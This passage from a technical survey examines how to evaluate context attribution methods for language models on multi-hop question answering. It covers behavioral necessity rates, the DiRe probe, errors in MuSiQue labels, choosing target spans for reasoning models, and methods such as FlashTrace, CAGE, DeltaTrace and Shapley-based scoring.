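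For a question that the model answers correctly with the full text, the other conditions suggest these readings:

| One gold item removed | Background removed | No text | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | the model depends on that item |
| right | right | right | the model can answer from memory or by guessing |
| right | right | wrong | the remaining text is enough |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | the model is sensitive to any deletion |

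If every removal gets its own control, a question with *k* gold items takes 2*k* + 2 runs, which is six for a two-hop question and ten for a four-hop one.

Tao and colleagues summarize the removals as the behavioral necessity rate (BNR): among questions answered correctly with the full text, how often removing one piece of gold evidence prevents the correct answer. Let *N* be the number of questions the model answers correctly with the full text, and *k*ᵢ the number of gold items in question *i*. Let *D*ᵢₕ be 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without item *h*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

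> BNR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*k*ᵢ) Σₕ (1 − *D*ᵢₕ)

In an invented example with four questions, the model answers the first, a two-hop question, correctly with the full text but fails after one of the two removals, which gives ½. It answers the second, also two-hop, correctly with the full text and after both removals, which gives 0. The third has four hops, and the model answers it correctly with the full text but fails after three of the four removals, which gives ¾. The model gets the fourth wrong even with the full text, so BNR excludes it. BNR is (½ + 0 + ¾) / 3, or about 42%. Pooling the eight removals would give 4/8, or 50%, because the four-hop question would count twice as much as each two-hop question.

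### Results for three current models

The audit covered 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors. The last two are adversarial sets, which add false reasoning chains to make shortcuts harder. The audit used a version of FalseCoTQA built on MuSiQue, while Plausible Distractors is built on HotpotQA. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

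| Benchmark | Full text | Background removed | One gold item removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The first three columns give accuracy over all questions. A language model graded the answers and accepted paraphrases, which partly explains why these accuracies are well above the exact-match scores that other researchers report on the same benchmarks. BNR can't be calculated from the accuracies, because it ignores questions that the model gets wrong with the full text and right after a deletion.

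On the three standard benchmarks, removing background text barely changes accuracy, so the drop after removing gold evidence comes from the evidence's content. Individual answers are a little less stable than the averages. In a comparison on MuSiQue that matched the lengths of the two deletions to within five tokens or 5%, removing only background eliminated between 2% and 3.5% of correct answers. A few points of MuSiQue's 27.4% might therefore come from deleting that much text, whatever its content. The problem is larger on FalseCoTQA, where removing only background lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 55.8%.

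The gap between MuSiQue and the other two standard datasets may be partly due to how much text Tao and colleagues deleted. On MuSiQue, they removed a whole gold paragraph. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they removed only the marked sentences from one article. The rest of that article's paragraph stayed in the prompt and may still reveal the answer.

Answers also survive because usually only one of the two gold paragraphs contains the answer. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) examined 700 HotpotQA questions and found that for 502 of them, the answer occurs in exactly one gold paragraph. The other paragraph is a bridge, which identifies the person or thing the answer is about. After the evaluator removes the bridge, a model can still find the answer by looking for the right kind of name or date.

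Bridges can't be the whole explanation, though. If, on those 502 questions, removing the bridge never changed the answer and removing the other paragraph always did, BNR on them would be 50%. Even if BNR were zero on all the other questions, the rate for the whole sample would be about 36%, more than twice the 16.6% that Tao and colleagues measured. The samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the models often give the right answer without the sentences that state it. The answer may come from memorized training data, a guess, or another part of the prompt.

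When long documents have no gold labels, a cruder check is to delete text at random. Tao and colleagues did this three times per question on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts, each time removing a random 20% stretch of the prompt. If every correct answer depended on one indispensable passage, about 51% (0.8³) would survive all three deletions. Between 75% and 82% did, which suggests that some didn't depend on a single passage. This result doesn't extend to long-context tasks in general, since the same deletions lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points on Loong, another long-document benchmark.

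### Disconnected reasoning

Researchers knew about these shortcuts before language models had memorized much. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls it disconnected reasoning when a model reaches an answer without connecting the supporting facts, as it can with the HotpotQA question about Vonnegut's novel.

The DiRe probe splits the supporting facts into two groups and runs the model once without each group. It then takes the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model could have answered the question without seeing all the facts together. When there are more than two facts, the probe tries every way of splitting them and counts a success if any split produces a correct answer.

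The language model XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. The probe estimated that only 17.5 points of that required combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler model. To check the probe, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. This version scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should if the probe works as intended.

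Trivedi and colleagues later used the probe in designing MuSiQue. In the MuSiQue paper, they report that a model trained to exploit disconnected reasoning reached an answer F1 of 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 37.8 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue also has the highest BNR of the three, so by both measures it is the hardest to answer through shortcuts.

BNR and DiRe can disagree about a single question. If a model keeps its answer without the bridge paragraph but loses it without the other one, BNR gives that question ½. DiRe counts it as fully disconnected if the surviving answer was the more confident of the two. DiRe is therefore closer to a test of whether a shortcut exists, while BNR measures the average effect of losing one item. As the 2020 paper acknowledges, the DiRe probe also unfairly penalizes a model that already knows one of the facts and connects it properly to the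 others. This was a minor concern for XLNet but is a serious one for current models.

### Raising the rate

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model would need every hop.

They first gave the people, works and places in each chain invented names, so that a model could not answer from memory. In their illustration, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and the answer becomes Harbor Museum, where a manuscript by Evan's son is on display. They kept the original passages in the prompt as background and added sentences about the invented entities to those passages. They also split some relations into two statements that must be combined to recover the relation. For example, the manuscript is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and entry E7 is displayed at Harbor Museum.

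Even when names are invented, a model can find the answer by picking the only museum in the text. So the researchers added complete competing paths, each of which leads to a different answer of the same type but fails one of the question's requirements. For example, Evan's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which is at West Museum. To choose the right museum, a model has to establish which writer is Evan's son.

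BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, averaged over the same three models. Accuracy with the full text fell but stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%. The increase in BNR was about as large among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so it doesn't come from a change in which questions qualified. The researchers also didn't use the deletion results to choose which questions to keep. Doing so would have guaranteed a high rate. Two annotators, with a third settling disagreements, accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions.

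A smaller experiment on 73 questions separates the factors, using two kinds of competing paths. A strict path fails the question only at the hop it is meant to protect, while a flexible path may fail at a later hop instead. The figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy with full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
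| The same, with flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both kinds | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The second row helps separate memory from shortcuts in the text. The model can't have memorized a museum assignment that the researchers invented, so when it still answered correctly after about 42% of the removals, it must have found or guessed the answer from the remaining text. The rise from 23.3% to 57.9% is harder to interpret because the researchers introduced the new names and the split relations at the same time.

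The rebuilt questions are also useful for attribution research because the researchers recorded exactly where each fact appears, which is more precise than MuSiQue's paragraph labels. However, the questions may be too hard for many of the models that attribution researchers use. Six earlier models, including GPT-4o, averaged 57.9% on the original questions and 18.2% on the rebuilt ones, so an evaluator who explains only correct answers would have few left.

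### What a low rate does to attribution scores

Suppose a model answers a HotpotQA question from one of the two gold paragraphs and ignores the other. One attribution method puts the paragraph that the model used in first place and a distractor in second. Another puts the two gold paragraphs in the top two places because both share words with the question. An evaluator who measures the share of gold paragraphs in the top two gives the first method 50% and the second 100%, although the first describes the model better. This metric penalizes an explanation for correctly leaving out a gold paragraph that the model did not use.

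It is hard to say how often this happens, because a low BNR doesn't prove that the model ignored any evidence. A model can use evidence and still answer from memory once that evidence is gone, as with the passage on Namibia's second president. Tao and colleagues also say that BNR measures whether an answer stays correct after a deletion, not whether the model used the hop internally. The DiRe paper includes a similar warning that a model's behavior on part of the text may differ in kind from its behavior on all of it.

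In the experiment on 73 questions, the second and third rows of the table use the same questions and the same gold evidence, but BNR differs by 27 points. The competing paths could have raised BNR in two ways. They may have forced the models to follow links that they had been skipping. Or the models may have followed those links all along, and the competing paths only made it harder to guess the answer once a link was removed.

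On MuSiQue, a perfectly faithful method should highlight somewhere between about 27% and 100% of the gold paragraphs in an average question. The figure would be about 27% if every answer that survived a paragraph's removal meant that the model hadn't used that paragraph, and 100% if none did. A method that recovers 60% of the gold evidence could therefore be missing much of what the model used or highlighting much that it didn't use.

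If removing a gold item breaks the answer and removing matched background text doesn't, that is much firmer evidence that the model depends on the item. An evaluator could keep only the gold items that pass this test as the ground truth, but this would discard about three quarters of MuSiQue's gold paragraphs for the models above. It would also favor attribution methods that delete one passage at a time, since the evaluator would be choosing the labels by the same operation. Reporting scores against both the full and the reduced set of labels would at least show whether the ranking of methods depends on which set is used.

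### The audit belongs to one model

The three models in the REALHOP audit had similar rates on the original MuSiQue questions, from 25.2% to 28.9%. These rates may not carry over to the small open-weight models on which researchers usually run attribution methods, because all three audited models are far more capable.

Smaller models should be able to answer fewer questions from memory. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B-Base without any documents. Its answers exactly matched the reference on 3.1% of 1,500 MuSiQue questions and 12.4% of 3,500 HotpotQA bridge questions. After a deletion, this model could therefore still answer few MuSiQue questions correctly from memory alone. That doesn't guarantee a high BNR, because XLNet also had little memorized knowledge and still used shortcuts in the text. The evaluator has to run the audit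 on the model whose outputs the attribution methods will explain, with the same prompt and grading method.

### Matched evidence conditions

Removing one item at a time is expensive for long chains. A cheaper calibration treats all the gold evidence as a block. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, puts each question to a model with no evidence, with the full text, with passages chosen by a search program, and with only the gold evidence, which he calls the oracle condition. If *S* is the model's score under each condition, the share of the possible benefit that the model gets from the full text is

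> (*S*_full − *S*_none) / (*S*_oracle − *S*_none)

The ratio is a share of the measured benefit from the gold evidence, so it makes sense only when the oracle score is higher than the score without evidence.

On 200 HotpotQA questions, three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.30 with no evidence, 0.67 to 0.73 with the full text and 0.77 to 0.80 with only the gold evidence. The models therefore reached about a third of their gold-evidence score without any text. On a synthetic set with invented facts, they scored almost zero without evidence and at least 0.90 with it, so a set like this is a much safer starting point for evaluations where the answer should depend on the gold evidence.

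For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the ratio of the average scores is (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241), or about 0.94. Xia calculates the ratio within groups of similar questions and averages the results, which gives 0.91. Depending on the model, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups failed the validity condition, and all of these consisted of comparison questions. The models scored 0.70 to 0.78 on these groups without any text, perhaps because a question about which of two films came out first includes both possible answers. With 500 questions, only 3 to 8 of 46 groups failed, so some of the failures were probably noise. Comparison questions are still a poor choice for testing attributions unless the evaluator first confirms that the model needs the text.

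An evaluator can't tell from these conditions which hop mattered. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a cross-lingual benchmark, proposes a version for two-hop questions that comes closer to showing this. It takes the model's score with both gold paragraphs and subtracts the highest of its scores with only the bridge paragraph, only the answer paragraph, and neither. A positive result is evidence that the model benefits from having both paragraphs. *XHotpotQA* also states that this does not prove faithful internal reasoning, and Xia likewise describes his conditions as measuring behavior, not mechanism.

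### Errors in the labels

So far the gold labels have been correct, and the doubt has concerned the model. Some of the labels are also wrong.

In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) checked 2,066 MuSiQue validation questions whose hops form a single straight chain. For each link in the chain, they tested whether the names it connects appear in the gold paragraphs. At least one link failed in 312 questions (about 15%). The starting entity was missing from every gold paragraph in 163 questions, and in 186 an intermediate entity was missing from at least one of the two paragraphs it should connect. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 95 of 6,785 questions had an unsupported link.

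The MuSiQue count probably overstates the benchmark's own errors. The test matches the words of a name, so a paragraph that uses a different name for the same thing fails. Bänziger and colleagues also had to extract some of the starting entities with GPT-4o-mini, which named the right one in 92 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Still, when a link is missing, a model can get the right answer only by supplying the link itself or skipping it, so no selection of gold paragraphs is a complete explanation. Some researchers avoid the problem by filtering the questions. *Hi-Q* (2026), for example, requires answers to cite gold documents only on 634 MuSiQue questions whose annotations its makers consider reliable enough.

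In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a related dataset, MuSiQue-Attribute. They asked ChatGPT to write out its reasoning, with quotations, for 5,000 MuSiQue training questions, and kept the 1,358 examples that passed automatic checks on the answer and the citations. One annotator then read 100 of these. In 9%, a model could find the answer by matching keywords alone. In 19%, the written reasoning was faulty despite a correct answer, usually because it left out a step. These are rough figures for MuSiQue as a whole, since they come from one annotator and from questions that ChatGPT had already answered correctly, 82% of which had only two hops.

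Reference answers can be wrong too. Tao and colleagues started with 80 questions, checked by hand those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and discarded seven as defective, which left the 73 used in the experiment. One of the seven asks who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. The reference answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of that father, and all nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza". Another asks which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do. Because the researchers checked only questions that most models failed, they would have missed any defective question where the models' answers happened to match the reference.

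Most defects of this kind don't affect BNR, because the model's answer counts as wrong from the start and the question is excluded. They matter more to an evaluator who also explains wrong answers. For example, "Mahmoud Mirza" is a reasonable answer to the question as written, and an attribution that traces this answer to the question's wording may be correct, even though the gold passages lead to someone else.

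## Deciding which output to explain when the model reasons first

The REALHOP audit compares final answers, so it doesn't depend on the reasoning a model writes before them. But an attribution method needs a target span, and many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. An evaluator can explain the answer alone, the whole response or one step of the reasoning. The correct explanation depends on which target the evaluator chooses, even for the same prompt and response.

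### One response, several correct explanations

In the variable-tracking example, the prompt contains VAR QXT = 58213, VAR LMB = QXT and VAR RWE = LMB. Suppose a model writes this before it answers "QXT, LMB, RWE":

> QXT is 58213. LMB copies QXT, so LMB is 58213. RWE copies LMB, so RWE is 58213.

By the time the model writes "RWE" in its answer, its reasoning already includes the value of RWE. The model can copy the name from that reasoning without looking it up in the prompt.

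| Target span | Text it can draw on directly | Assignments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| "RWE" in the answer | the last reasoning sentence | all three |
| The reasoning sentence about LMB | the first reasoning sentence and the second assignment | the first two |
| The whole response | all three assignments and the question | all three |

A method that explains the answer may therefore be right to give nearly all of its score to the reasoning. If the evaluator checks how much of the score went to the three assignments, the method does badly even though it described the last step of the computation correctly. But someone debugging a long document usually wants the original evidence, and several recent methods try to trace the score back to it.

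Explaining the whole response avoids this problem, but most of the response's tokens are connecting words or restatements of the question. The explanation therefore credits both the evidence and the prompt text that shaped the wording.

Even the answer can be hard to delimit, because the text after a model's end-of-thinking marker can be long and often summarizes the reasoning (*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). That paper splits both the reasoning and this final text into units at blank lines, which gives an evaluator smaller targets to choose from. An earlier unit may be more informative than the one just before the answer. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the answer's probability often settles in one step well before the reasoning ends and stays the same through later steps.

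### The pilot behind FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues, who presented FlashTrace at ICML 2026, observe that existing tools tend to credit a model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input, a problem they call absorption. In their pilot on RULER's variable tracking task, Qwen-3 8B answered correctly twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, the share of the attribution that reached the prompt fell from 19% to 7%, and evidence recovery, measured in the top 10% of prompt tokens, fell from 26% to 9%.

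These figures come from a single example, according to the appendix in both the first version of the paper and the fourth, from May 2026. The main text names AttnLRP as the method, but the appendix lists a perturbation method for the recovery figures. In the direct condition, where the model wrote no reasoning, 81% of the attribution also went somewhere other than the prompt. It probably went to the answer's own earlier tokens, so reasoning accounts for only part of the absorption.

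The two results also measure different things, because Pan and colleagues leave the model's own tokens out of the ranking when they calculate recovery. If reasoning took 93% of the score but the prompt tokens stayed in the same order, recovery wouldn't change. The fall in recovery from 26% to 9% therefore means that the order of the prompt tokens got worse, which absorption alone doesn't explain. How often this happens is unclear, since published recovery figures for AttnLRP on variable tracking range from about 20% in Pan and colleagues' tables to over 70% in *DeltaTrace*.

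### How FlashTrace works

FlashTrace first runs the model once over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and stores the internal values. It then asks how much each source token contributed to the vector that represents the target in each layer. For a contribution *z* to a target vector *y*, the score is

> proximity(*z*, *y*) = max(0, ‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*y* − *z*‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If *y* is (4, 2) and *z* is (1, 1), removing *z* shrinks the total from 6 to 4, so the score is 2. A contribution of (−1, −1) points the other way and scores 0, so text that counts against the output gets no score of its own.

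Explaining a span of 5,000 tokens this way would normally mean 5,000 separate calculations. FlashTrace adds the target tokens' vectors together and explains the sum. This is cheap because a source token *j* contributes α*ᵢⱼ**v*ⱼ to target token *i*, where α*ᵢⱼ* is an attention weight and *v*ⱼ doesn't depend on the target. The contributions to the whole span therefore add up to

> *v*ⱼ · Σᵢ α*ᵢⱼ*

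so the method calculates the expensive vector *v*ⱼ only once and adds up ordinary numbers for the rest. For a 5,000-token span, it took under 20 seconds, against more than 38 minutes for IFR, the method it builds on. One risk is that two target tokens with opposing meanings partly cancel in the sum. Pan and colleagues mention this possibility but did not see it harm their results.

Span-wise aggregation makes it practical to explain long targets, but an explanation of the answer would still stop at the reasoning. FlashTrace therefore runs again to trace further back. The first pass explains the answer and gives every earlier token a score. The second pass explains the reasoning tokens, weighting each by its first-pass score so that sentences that mattered more for the answer count more. Further passes repeat this step. Pan and colleagues call these passes hops, but they don't correspond to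 the hops in a multi-hop question.

The final score of each prompt token is a weighted sum over passes:

> *w*_final = *w*⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀*w*⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁*w*⁽²⁾ + …

Here *w*⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the prompt tokens' scores from pass *k*, counting from zero, and ρₖ is the share of that pass's score that fell on the reasoning. In a made-up example, the first pass assigns 0.90 to the reasoning, 0.04 to the three assignments and 0.06 to the rest of the prompt. The second assigns 0.50 to the reasoning, 0.40 to the assignments and 0.10 to the rest. The assignments' total is then 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.40, and the total for the rest of the prompt is 0.15. The assignments' share of the prompt's score rises from 40% to 73%. The remaining 0.45 stays on the reasoning unless the evaluator runs another pass.

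### Does the second pass help?

Pan and colleagues use one recursive pass in their experiments and tested that choice on MoreHopQA. Both measures below track how far the model's probability for its response falls as the evaluator deletes the highest-scored prompt text, and lower values are better.

| Recursive passes | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
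| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

They write that direct attribution "performs poorly" and that one recursive pass "significantly improves faithfulness". The table doesn't support this. One pass makes RISE slightly worse and improves MAS by 0.004, or about 2%, and the table gives no error estimates. Even without recursion, FlashTrace does better on this dataset than IFR, whose RISE is 0.146, so its advantage here seems to come from how it aggregates the span.

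The choice of target doesn't support the claim either. The first pass explains only the answer, but the deletion test uses the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. This mismatch should, if anything, favor recursion, because the second pass brings the reasoning into the explanation. Recursion may still move credit from the reasoning to the prompt, as Pan and colleagues' plots show, without much changing the ranking of the prompt tokens, and RISE depends only on that ranking.

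Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. The exhaustive version scored 0.116 on RISE and 0.193 on MAS and took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. They describe the two as matching, but the gap of 0.012 is larger than any difference in the recursion table.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) presents a method for models that process both images and text. It criticizes FlashTrace for following only a limited number of reasoning steps, and its own method adds up all direct and indirect paths instead. On MoreHopQA, at least, following more steps with FlashTrace brought no gain.

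A badly matched target can make an explanation score worse. When Pan and colleagues explained only the last token of the output on HotpotQA, evidence recovery fell from 0.384 to 0.161 and RISE rose from 0.033 to 0.214. They conclude that one token can't represent a whole output. That is probably true, but the deletion test measured the probability of the whole response, which put an explanation of one token at a disadvantage.

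### A graph of sentences

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents another way to trace an output back to the prompt. Its framework, CAGE, works with any existing attribution method. CAGE scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, in the prompt or in the output. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming weights sum to 1. These weights form a graph, and CAGE passes credit backward along every path until it reaches the prompt.

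Suppose that in the variable-tracking response, the answer's "RWE" gets 0.8 of its weight from the last reasoning sentence and 0.2 from the third assignment. The last reasoning sentence depends equally on the third assignment and the reasoning sentence before it, which in turn depends equally on the second assignment and the first reasoning sentence. That one depends only on the first assignment. These weights are invented, but the calculation is CAGE's:

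- third assignment: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6
- second assignment: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2
- first assignment: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2

If the matrix *A* holds the direct weights, the same sum over all paths is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. The older approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, keeps only the direct weights from the prompt, so it would give the third assignment 0.2 and the other two nothing. CAGE finds all three, but credit tends to shrink as it passes back through more sentences, so a small score for an early link doesn't mean the link was unnecessary.

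How much this helps depends on the method that supplies the weights. On MoreHopQA with Qwen 3 8B, CAGE lowered RISE from 0.305 to 0.230 when the weights came from deleting sentences, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 when they came from attention combined with integrated gradients. Deletion may benefit more because removing a prompt sentence leaves the reasoning in place, and the answer can still draw on it. The direct effect of the deletion is therefore small, and the resulting order is noisy.

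Walker and Ewetz also tested grade-school arithmetic problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." They counted a real problem sentence as covered if its share of the score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With deletion weights on the same model, coverage rose from 0.230 to 0.425. With integrated gradients, it went from 0.582 to 0.580. The measure assumes that every sentence in a problem matters about equally, and the padding is much easier to ignore than RULER's near-identical needles.

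Setting negative scores to zero keeps the arithmetic stable, since signs can otherwise flip back and forth along a path, but it also discards any evidence against the answer. In a test on 100 MoreHopQA inputs with deletion weights, RISE was 0.186 with both of CAGE's rules and 0.214 with neither. With the attention-based weights, the rules made almost no difference, and dropping the rule about summing to 1 was slightly better. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct reading of the model's computation. Pan and colleagues add that the computation it requires limits its use on long prompts.

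### Signed shares of one measured change

*DeltaTrace* starts from a quantity that anyone can measure. The evaluator stores the response *y* and selects the positions *T* to explain. The target score is the log-probability of the tokens at those positions:

> *F*(*x*; *y*) = Σ_{*t* ∈ *T*} log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

The method calculates *F* with the original prompt and again with every source token replaced by an end-of-sequence token, then divides the difference among the source tokens. A token's share is positive if it supports the response and negative if it opposes it. The shares add up to the measured difference, so adding the shares of the tokens in a sentence gives a meaningful score for that sentence.

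Multiplying an ordinary gradient by the change in input doesn't generally give the exact change in output. If part of the model computes *a*² and *a* goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which gives a predicted rise of 6 × 2 = 12. *DeltaTrace* uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4, and 4 × 2 gives exactly 8. It constructs such a slope for every operation and multiplies these slopes backward through the network.

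When two inputs of an operation change together, there is more than one way to split the resulting change between them. If *a* goes from 2 to 4 and *b* from 3 to 5, their product rises by 14. Changing *a* first credits *a* with 6 and *b* with 8, while changing *b* first credits *a* with 10 and *b* with 4. For such products, *DeltaTrace* averages the two splits, crediting *a* with 8 and *b* with 6. All three splits add up to 14, so additivity can't show which one is faithful. The shares also describe only one comparison, with a prompt that has had all its evidence and distractors removed at once.

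*DeltaTrace* has no separate pass through the reasoning. If *T* covers the whole response, the score includes the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and the evidence is credited where the model first used it. If *T* covers only the answer, the words of the reasoning stay fixed, but the model still processes them together with the altered prompt, so its internal representations of them change. The score then captures the prompt's influence through those representations but misses its effect on which words the model wrote.

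For evidence recovery, the paper explains the answer tokens on variable tracking and the full response on needle tasks and HotpotQA. The results for the two targets therefore measure somewhat different things, even though they appear side by side.

### Keeping the response or letting the model answer again

Most evaluations of these methods change the prompt but keep the original response fixed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the existing measures as tests of what the context contributed to that response. The alternative is to let the model write a new response to the altered prompt. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both kinds of test. It measures how much the average log-probability of the original response falls, and how similar in meaning the new response is to the original.

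When the response is held fixed, the measured effect depends largely on which span is scored. Suppose a model finds a seven-digit needle, copies it into its reasoning and repeats it in the answer. If the evaluator deletes the needle but keeps the reasoning, the answer's probability barely changes, because the model can still copy the number from the reasoning. Scoring the whole response does show a drop, at the number's first occurrence. If each digit is one token and its probability falls from near certainty to about one in ten, the total log-probability falls by 7 × 2.3, or about 16 in natural-log units. Averaged over a 400-token response, that is only 0.04 per token.

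Explaining a fixed response doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same answer some other way. The behavioral necessity rate measures this by letting the model answer again. The two results can differ and both be correct. For example, a model might copy the passage on Namibia's second president into its reasoning nearly word for word, which makes the fixed response depend heavily on the passage, and still give the right name from memory when the passage is removed.

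New responses vary from one run to the next. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) argues that a single chain of reasoning is inadequate for judging causes, because the model could have written many others, and recommends sampling the later text repeatedly. The model may also rewrite a reasoning step after the researcher removes it, so the paper counts how many new samples it takes for the step's content to disappear. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which looks for the reasoning steps that matter most, collected 100 continuations for 10 correct and 10 incorrect solutions in one of its experiments. An evaluator with thousands of retrieval prompts would probably have to limit resampling to a subset of them.

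### Keeping only correct answers

Pan and colleagues explained only responses with a correct final answer, because they expected the reasoning behind wrong answers to be flawed and to add noise. They sampled 100 correct responses per dataset, except on the long version of HotpotQA, where the model got only 66 right.

Filtering out the model's wrong answers is well justified when the score is evidence recovery, because a planted needle can't be the right explanation for an answer that came from somewhere else. But the results then don't show whether a method works on errors, which people are most likely to want explained.

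The fourth version of the FlashTrace paper adds a run on HotpotQA without the filter. FlashTrace still had the lowest RISE of the three methods tested: 0.036 at 2,048 tokens, compared with 0.059 for IFR and 0.383 for AttnLRP. Pan and colleagues conclude that the filter didn't produce their earlier gains. But the main HotpotQA test used 1,024 tokens, so the new run changed both the length and the filter. The new run also pools right and wrong answers, so a method could fail on most of the wrong ones and still have a good average.

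Some evidence suggests that the two groups differ. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) sampled 50 new continuations at each reasoning step of mathematical problems and measured how often they led to the same final answer. For a model without a thinking mode, the steps that most often affected the answer in correct responses were those that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. In incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer most often had this effect, which suggests that the model often made up the answer at the end. Tracing such an answer back through the reasoning would credit text that had little influence on it.

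Responses can be filtered by whether the reasoning helped, as well as by correctness. For most of its models, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calculates attributions only on responses where the full reasoning does better than no reasoning. This selects reasoning that is worth explaining, but it excludes cases where a model writes reasoning it doesn't need.

### Explaining a wrong answer

When the model makes an error, a more specific target can help. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one. Its target is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, so anything in the prompt that raises both logits equally cancels out. In one case, a user asks for a Shakespearean itinerary of a trip to Japan without any commas. The explanation covers only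 why a small Qwen model wrote a comma instead of " and", which would have followed the instruction.

Finding the pair of tokens is the hard part. Four language models each proposed the first token at which the response went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The replacement token had to put the response back on a correct path, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Only some failures passed:

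| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent, with long prompts | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

The method could address about a fifth of the failures, those with a single identifiable mistake. It doesn't cover most errors that build up over several steps, and Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or steps in future work.

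Among the usable cases, a map of input scores alone revealed the cause of most failures on the three benchmarks other than MATH. Many MATH errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced scores through the model's layers. In one, the model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1, and no word in the prompt explains this error in calculating a power. People judged whether a map revealed the cause, so these results partly measure plausibility. A deletion experiment gives firmer support, because masking about two of the highest-scored input tokens, on average, was enough to make the model stop predicting the wrong token.

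Tan and colleagues didn't test needle tasks, but the approach should be easier to apply there. When a model returns the number from a neighboring needle, the evaluator knows both numbers in advance and can compare the first digits that differ. For a wrong answer to a MuSiQue question, someone still has to find where the reasoning first went wrong.

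## How attribution methods treat chained and repeated evidence

After fixing the target span, the evaluator scores the passages. Two attribution methods can both describe a model accurately and still rank the passages differently, because they compare different versions of the prompt. The rankings differ most when an answer depends on a chain of facts or when a fact appears in the prompt more than once.

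### Four scoring rules

Let *v*(*S*) be the probability that the model gives the target answer when the prompt contains the question and a set *S* of passages, and let *N* be the set of all *n* passages.

Leave-one-out removes passage *i* from the full prompt and measures the drop:

> *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Single-text contribution does the reverse. As Wang and colleagues describe it in the TracLLM paper, the evaluator shows the model passage *i* with nothing else but the question:

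> *v*({*i*})

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the answer's probability at the moment that passage arrives:

> φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

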